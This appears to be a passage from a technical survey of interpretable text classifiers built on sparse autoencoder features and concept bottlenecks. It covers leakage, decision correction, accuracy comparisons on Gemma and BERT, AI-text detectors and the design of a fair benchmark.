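Each ClassifSAE feature comes from a single vector that summarises the whole text, so Le Bail and colleagues used integrated gradients to trace the features to words. This method moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real text and adds up how strongly each word affects the feature at each step. They applied it to an article that Pythia-1B had wrongly assigned to the World category, about Lithuania's basketball team beating the United States. Two of the three active features belonged to Sports, but the third was a World feature that responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", a news agency's tag.

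This explanation is useful because it suggests a specific mistake that a reader can check. Deleting the agency tag and rerunning the classifier would show whether the tag caused the error. The check matters because Le Bail and colleagues themselves describe gradient-based attributions as noisy.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts the class from those concepts. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) applied this to text. In a restaurant review, for example, the concept "Food" can be positive, negative or unknown, and the final classifier predicts the overall rating from such values. The concepts are named before training, so people do not have to interpret them afterwards, as they do with sparse features.

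The drawback is that somebody has to choose the concepts and label examples. Text Bottleneck Models use GPT-4 for the labelling and train a linear classifier on its answers. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this takes several queries per text, which limited the method to about 250 texts per data set. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, avoid concept labels. They attach small modules to several layers of a transformer, pool the activations over the tokens, and train the output layer to use only these pooled values. They name the concepts from typical phrases and examples, so the names need the same tests as those of sparse features.

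Even a concept with a fixed name can carry information that the name does not cover. This is called leakage. Suppose that a classifier predicts whether a restaurant review is positive and one of its concepts is "mentions prices". Two reviews both mention prices, but the model gives the positive one a concept score of 0.95 and the negative one 0.75:

| Review | Mentions prices | Concept score | Concept at a threshold of 0.5 | Class at a threshold of 0.85 |
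|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good value and friendly staff | yes | 0.95 | yes | positive |
| Overpriced and slow | yes | 0.75 | yes | negative |

The concept prediction is correct for both reviews, but the final classifier can distinguish them by their exact scores. A reader would see "mentions prices: yes" in both explanations, which wouldn't show why the classes differ.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal condition for this. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's representation of it and Y the class, the concept leaks information about the task when

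I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information. If every review in a balanced data set mentions prices, the true concept provides no information about the class, but scores like those in the table would provide a full bit. Concepts can also leak information about one another.

The risk of leakage depends on how the two parts are trained. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three options. In independent training, the final classifier learns from the true yes-or-no labels, so it cannot learn to use the difference between 0.75 and 0.95. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of a finished concept model. In joint training, both parts are trained together, so the concept scores can shift in ways that improve the final classifier's predictions. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in the example, but it would also discard real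 differences in certainty.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make predictions worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one linear classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, the difference suggests leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) instead proposes leakage scores based on mutual information.

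A classifier can have a low leakage score even if its concepts don't explain its decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage scores for four image classifiers. A standard concept bottleneck had a task leakage of 0.0523, while a design called ECBM had 0.0017. But ECBM predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so its predictions don't depend on extra information in the concepts.

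Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. A strict bottleneck can only be accurate if the concepts contain all the information relevant to the class, and real concept lists seldom do. If a list of animal traits omits scales, a strict model will struggle to recognise reptiles. *CLMN* (2025) notes that concept bottlenecks often perform worse than the original models because they lose information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model is better judged by whether its predictions improve when an expert corrects the concept values than by whether it is free of leakage.

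That is a good argument for a system that experts correct as they use it, but it is weaker when the purpose is to explain decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can explain itself fully, whether it leaks or not. But a strict model's concepts do account for its own decisions, including the wrong ones, whereas a leaky model can use information that its labels don't cover. If a classifier needs more than its concepts provide, it would be better to put the rest in a separate term, like w·e in the score decomposition. Readers could then see how much of the decision remains unexplained. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a bypass as leakage too, but this leakage can be measured for every text.

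Sparse features have no true concept values, so leakage depends on their labels. If a classifier uses weak activations of the "Space Shuttle" feature to detect other articles, the label describes only part of the reason for its prediction. Absorption has the same effect, since a feature labelled "short" can also carry the information that a word starts with S. Developers can look for such cases by having people mark a sample of texts for the labelled property, then comparing how well these marks and the feature's activations predict the class. They could also replace every non-zero activation with 1. This worked well for the static embeddings of Faruqui and colleagues, but it would give weak activations as much influence as strong ones unless the developer also set a threshold.

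### Correcting a decision or the classifier

A reader can use the score decomposition to correct a single decision. Suppose the "share prices" feature was active in article A by mistake, because the text said the chipmaker "shares its design" with a partner. Setting the feature's activation to zero removes its contribution of 1.5, so the score falls from 0.5 to −1.0 and the article's label changes to Sci/Tech.

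If the same mistake keeps occurring, the developer can change the classifier. In a new linear classifier, setting a feature's weight to zero removes that feature from every decision, which would be the obvious response to a feature for news agency tags. For an existing BERT classifier, the developer would have to subtract zⱼdⱼ from the hidden state each time the model runs, or retrain the model on articles without the tags.

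Ranjbar and colleagues tested a similar control on toxicity detection, where classifiers may treat any mention of a social group as a sign of abuse. They adjusted gates on individual concepts to reduce this sensitivity without retraining the encoder, but they do not claim to have solved the fairness problem. They also compared removing the concepts that most supported a prediction with removing the same number at random. A larger effect from removing the chosen concepts shows that the output layer relies on them.

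Corrections can fail if narrower features, such as those for particular names or places, carry the same information as the feature the user sets to zero. In a leaky model, a correction can also remove too much. If a user changes "mentions prices" from 0.75 to 0, the classifier also loses the sentiment hidden in that score. Before deploying a correction, a developer should therefore run the changed classifier on labelled texts and compare its decisions with the previous ones, including on texts unrelated to the original mistake.

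## How accurate classifiers built on sparse features are

A classifier that uses only sparse features lacks the information in the reconstruction error, so it might be less accurate than one that uses the original hidden states. On static embeddings, SPINE raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others. For transformers, two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

An SAE computes the activations z from the hidden state h alone, so they can't contain information about the class Y that h lacks:

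I(z; Y) ≤ I(h; Y).

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this loss of information to explain why sparse features do worse than hidden states at detecting known concepts. But a classifier trained on few examples can't use all the information in h. If one sparse feature already represents complaints, the classifier needs to learn only one weight, whereas a probe on h has to learn how to combine hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Sparse features could therefore still be more accurate when labelled data are scarce.

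### A result in favour of sparse features

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, used ready-made SAEs for three versions of Gemma 2, a family of generative models from Google. Their nine text data sets included toxic comments in five languages, bank customers' questions and opinions on abortion. Their preferred method has four steps:

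1. Encode the hidden state of every token at one layer.
2. Add up each feature's activations over the whole text.
3. Replace sums above 1 with 1 and all others with 0.
4. Train a logistic regression on all the features, of which there are between 16,384 and 131,072.

One baseline was a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state. The other used TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that occur in few texts.

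Gallifant and colleagues conclude that the sparse features beat both baselines on most tasks, with middle layers usually doing best. Their detailed results for toxicity in the original languages are much closer. These are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 of the classes:

| Model and input | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, sparse features | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.766 |
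| Gemma 2 9B, last hidden state | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.765 |
| Instruction-tuned 9B, sparse features | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.751 |
| Instruction-tuned 9B, last hidden state | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.755 |

Sparse features and hidden states each score higher in three of the six comparisons, and no gap exceeds 0.014. The paper reports a wider gap on toxicity in an experiment that varied the amount of training data, with 0.85–0.90 for sparse features and 0.80–0.85 for hidden states. The two sets of figures may average over different combinations of training and test languages, and the size of the advantage is uncertain.

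The method also takes a long time to interpret, because its logistic regression can give a weight to every feature that is ever active. If a person needed three minutes per feature, reading 50 would take two and a half hours and reading 16,384 would take more than 800. Using only the 50 features that differed most between the classes lowered the score at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from 0.794 to 0.76, but raised it at layer 31 of the instruction-tuned model from 0.751 to 0.77.

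### Stronger baselines

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader test on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Its main results come from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

They encoded only the last token, kept the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. As baselines, they trained five kinds of classifier on the same token's hidden state: logistic regression with and without principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing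 gives an AUC of 0.5.

A developer has to choose a method before seeing the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues imitated this by picking the method with the best validation score for each task, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines and sparse classifiers together. With up to 1,024 training examples, they picked a sparse classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

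They then made the tasks harder, because better axes should help most on hard tasks. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. Sparse features did not meaningfully improve results on average in any of these conditions, and the results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

Sparse classifiers also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the surrounding task into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. Its label would therefore need to include the language.

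These experiments used only the last token, whereas earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for sparse features pooled over the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried taking each feature's maximum over all tokens. They also gave the dense baseline a better way to use the whole text, attention pooling, which computes the score

s = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ·v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σᵤ exp(xᵤ·q),

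where xₜ is the hidden state of token t. Training learns the vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what counts as evidence for the class. Suppose that in a text of ten tokens, one has xₜ·v = 4 and the others have 0. A plain average gives a score of 0.4. If xₜ·q is 3 for the relevant token and 0 for the others, that token gets a weight of 0.69 and the score is 2.8.

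The better baseline reduced the sparse classifiers' wins by more than half:

| Sparse features from | Hidden states from | Data sets where sparse features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

The paper describes a sample of 60 data sets for the pooling experiments, but these percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. With either total, the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% depends on only a handful of data sets.

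### What can explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Gallifant and colleagues | Kantamneni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Three versions of Gemma 2 | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B |
| Text data | 9 data sets, some with many classes | 113 yes-or-no tasks |
| Pooling of sparse features | Sum over all tokens | Last token, or maximum over all tokens |
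| Features used | Usually all | Usually 16 or 128 |
| Activations | Rounded to 0 or 1 | Graded |
| Dense baseline | Last token | Last token, or attention pooling |
| Measure | Macro F1 | AUC |

Gallifant and colleagues compared sparse features from every token with the hidden state of a single token, and this weaker baseline probably explains part of the disagreement. In the other study, which kept the model and tasks the same, sparse features won more often under a similar imbalance and less often with a better dense baseline.

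In their survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both papers examine pooling, so its presence in one can't explain why they disagree. The win rates support this, since sparse features won just 19.6% of the time even when they had the whole text and the baseline had only the last token. Something other than pooling must therefore contribute to Gallifant and colleagues' more favourable results.

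Rounding the activations is one possible explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues tried it and got worse results, but they rounded each feature's maximum instead of its sum. If a feature activates at 0.3 on each of four tokens, the sum is 1.2 and rounds to 1, while the maximum is 0.3 and rounds to 0. So their test doesn't rule out a benefit from rounding sums. The number of features is another possible explanation, since their sparse classifiers improved on almost every task as they added features.

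Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the whole difference can't be attributed to the baselines without a comparison that uses the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. Until someone makes that comparison, the evidence supports only the claim that classifiers built on sparse features can be nearly as accurate as those built on hidden states, and that their reported advantage depends heavily on how the two are compared.

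### Detectors of AI-written text

Sparse features have done better in detecting AI-written text. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) took features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and used each feature's maximum activation over the text. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers scored each label by the rank correlation between the activation levels it predicted and the actual levels on 50 documents. They kept the features whose labels scored above 0.7 and trained a logistic regression on them with an L1 penalty.

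They built three versions. One used ready-made SAEs, and another trained those SAEs further on texts from the task. The third first fine-tuned Gemma as a detector and then adapted the SAEs to its changed hidden states. The training data contained 610,000 documents by people and 41 language models. The table gives F1 scores in per cent on held-out documents from the same collection and on three test sets from other sources:

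| Detector | Same source | New set 1 | New set 2 | RAID benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Over 930 stylistic features | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Ready-made SAEs | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| SAEs adapted to the texts | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| SAEs on fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The adapted SAEs scored 7 points lower than the fine-tuned model on familiar data but up to 17 points higher on new data. Requiring good labels lowered their scores only slightly. Without the label threshold, they scored 92.6 on familiar data and 92.2 on the second new set, the same as with it. The threshold lowered the ready-made SAEs' score on that set by 8 points.

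This doesn't show that sparsity made the detectors more robust. The two SAE detectors that generalised best left Gemma's weights unchanged, which may have helped because fine-tuning can make a network rely on peculiarities of its training data. A dense probe on the same frozen hidden states might have generalised equally well, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

F1 also doesn't show how well a detector works when it must rarely accuse people wrongly of using AI. On RAID, the SAEs on the fine-tuned model had the highest F1, but when at most 5% of human texts could be wrongly flagged, they caught only 64.5% of the AI texts, while the SAEs adapted to the texts caught 84.4%.

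It is less clear how many features an auditor would have to read, because Dugan and colleagues plot accuracy against the minimum label score rather than the number of features with non-zero weights. Published features are numbered as high as 15,950, which suggests about 16,000 candidates per layer, or 65,000 in total before any selection.

For an individual decision, the auditor sees the features with the largest contributions and their labels. These are some of the strongest features from detectors of AI-written peer reviews, with the number of documents that activate them:

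| Feature | Evidence for | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold headings | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "thorough" | Llama | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "See" used to point to another passage | Human | 42,744 | 755 |

An auditor could reasonably reject the first feature, since a formatting change would remove it. Nearly every trained detector, including the one with stylistic features, scored close to 100% on these reviews, and the list also helps explain why the task was so easy.

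To test the explanations, the researchers had a language model rewrite texts to remove one labelled feature at a time. Features with larger contributions tended to affect the decision more. With the label threshold, the rank correlations were about 0.8 for peer reviews and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the general collection. In an informal check, about half of the labels examined described their features almost perfectly, while others left out conditions. For example, if a feature is active on "Tom" only after "Hello", a label that mentions only "Tom" is too broad.

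The explanations also help people evade detection. A plain request to make a text sound more human changed at most 8.7% of the decisions, while three rounds of rewriting with the list of active features changed 60% to 100% of them.

### Finding patterns nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that tests on known labels miss the main use of SAEs. Researchers can train a toxicity classifier directly because they already know which concept they want to detect, but if they want to learn what makes a headline popular, they have to find the relevant concept first. An SAE's dictionary gives them candidates to search.

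Their main example of such a search is HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025. It trains an SAE on vectors for whole texts, selects the features that best predict an outcome, and uses a language model to describe each one. It found that mentions of surprise or shock in news headlines predicted more engagement, and that mentions of food safety problems in restaurant reviews predicted lower ratings. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than direct prompting of a language model, topic models, word sequences or the original text vectors, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

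This evidence supports the argument, although the two papers share authors. The method also has a safeguard that a classifier on sparse features lacks. People or a language model can label the texts for a concept found through a feature, then test whether that concept predicts the outcome. If the feature misses half the headlines about surprise, the new labels can still include them. A developer could then build the final classifier on those labels and stop using the SAE.

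Kantamneni and colleagues' results only partly support the case for discovery. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the data set's labels were indeed ungrammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 sentences, and the majority classification differed from the data set's label for 25% of them. On those sentences, the feature matched the majority considerably more often than an ordinary probe did. However, the researchers could also find labelling errors with the probe.

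Another feature separated AI-written from human texts with an AUC of 0.82 by responding to punctuation. It revealed a flaw in the data, since the AI texts usually ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space. Running an ordinary probe on millions of tokens from other texts revealed the same flaw. But a probe gives only one direction for the whole class, whereas a dictionary can separate several reasons for the same prediction.

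Peng and colleagues don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they accept that some researchers care mainly about those. Their distinction suggests that in text classification, researchers could use SAEs to look for possible reasons that nobody thought to label, then compare classifiers built on those features with ordinary ones to decide whether to keep the features as inputs.

### What has been measured on BERT

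The results from Gemma may not carry over to BERT. In a generative model such as Gemma, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. Every hidden state in BERT can reflect the whole text, so averaging them may be a stronger baseline than averaging Gemma's.

None of the four BERT studies so far compares a whole-text classifier on plain BERT's sparse features with a tuned probe on the same hidden states, so they don't show how much accuracy such a classifier loses. Le Bail and colleagues measured agreement with a fine-tuned model's own decisions rather than accuracy on the true labels. Clavié and colleagues ranked documents, Berend labelled single words, and Kerrigan and colleagues explored an existing news classifier with SAEfarer. The missing comparison would take little compute for a model of BERT's size.

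### A fair comparison

The studies of Gemma show what such an experiment needs to control:

1. **Use the same data.** Every classifier gets the same training, validation and test texts, plus a test set from another source. The developer should check for giveaways such as length. In the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, one feature reached an AUC of about 0.99 on three different AG News tasks, apparently by detecting the length of the text.
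2. **Offer the same pooling.** Sparse features and hidden states should both get the CLS token, the mean, the maximum and attention pooling, with validation data deciding between them. Requiring the maximum for both would be unfair, because it works poorly on BERT-like coordinates that have no special meaning. The 8.7% win rate also came from unequal options, since only the hidden states had attention pooling.
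3. **Tune a dense probe.** Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend giving it the same labels and the same tuning budget as the sparse classifier. A fully fine-tuned BERT is a useful second reference, but its hidden states differ from those the SAE describes.
4. **Include a bag-of-words model.** It should have an L1 penalty too, so that one can limit the number of words it uses.
5. **Report accuracy against reading effort.** The developer trains each sparse classifier with 10, 50 and 500 non-zero weights, for example, and counts how many of the features have labels that pass a test on unseen texts.
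6. **Repeat the training.** New SAEs can have different features, so the results should cover several. Differences also need error margins. With 1,000 test texts and 90% accuracy, the standard error is about one percentage point.

Here are invented accuracies for such a test, in which a dense probe reaches 91%:

| Non-zero weights | Words | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 82% |
| 50 | 82% | 88% |
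| 500 | 88% | 90% |

With 50 sparse features, the classifier is as accurate as a bag-of-words model with 500 words and 3 points less accurate than the dense probe. A developer can choose between the sparse classifier's shorter explanation and the dense probe's higher accuracy. The bag-of-words model would be the better choice if it matched the sparse classifier's accuracy at every number of inputs, because words don't need to be interpreted first.
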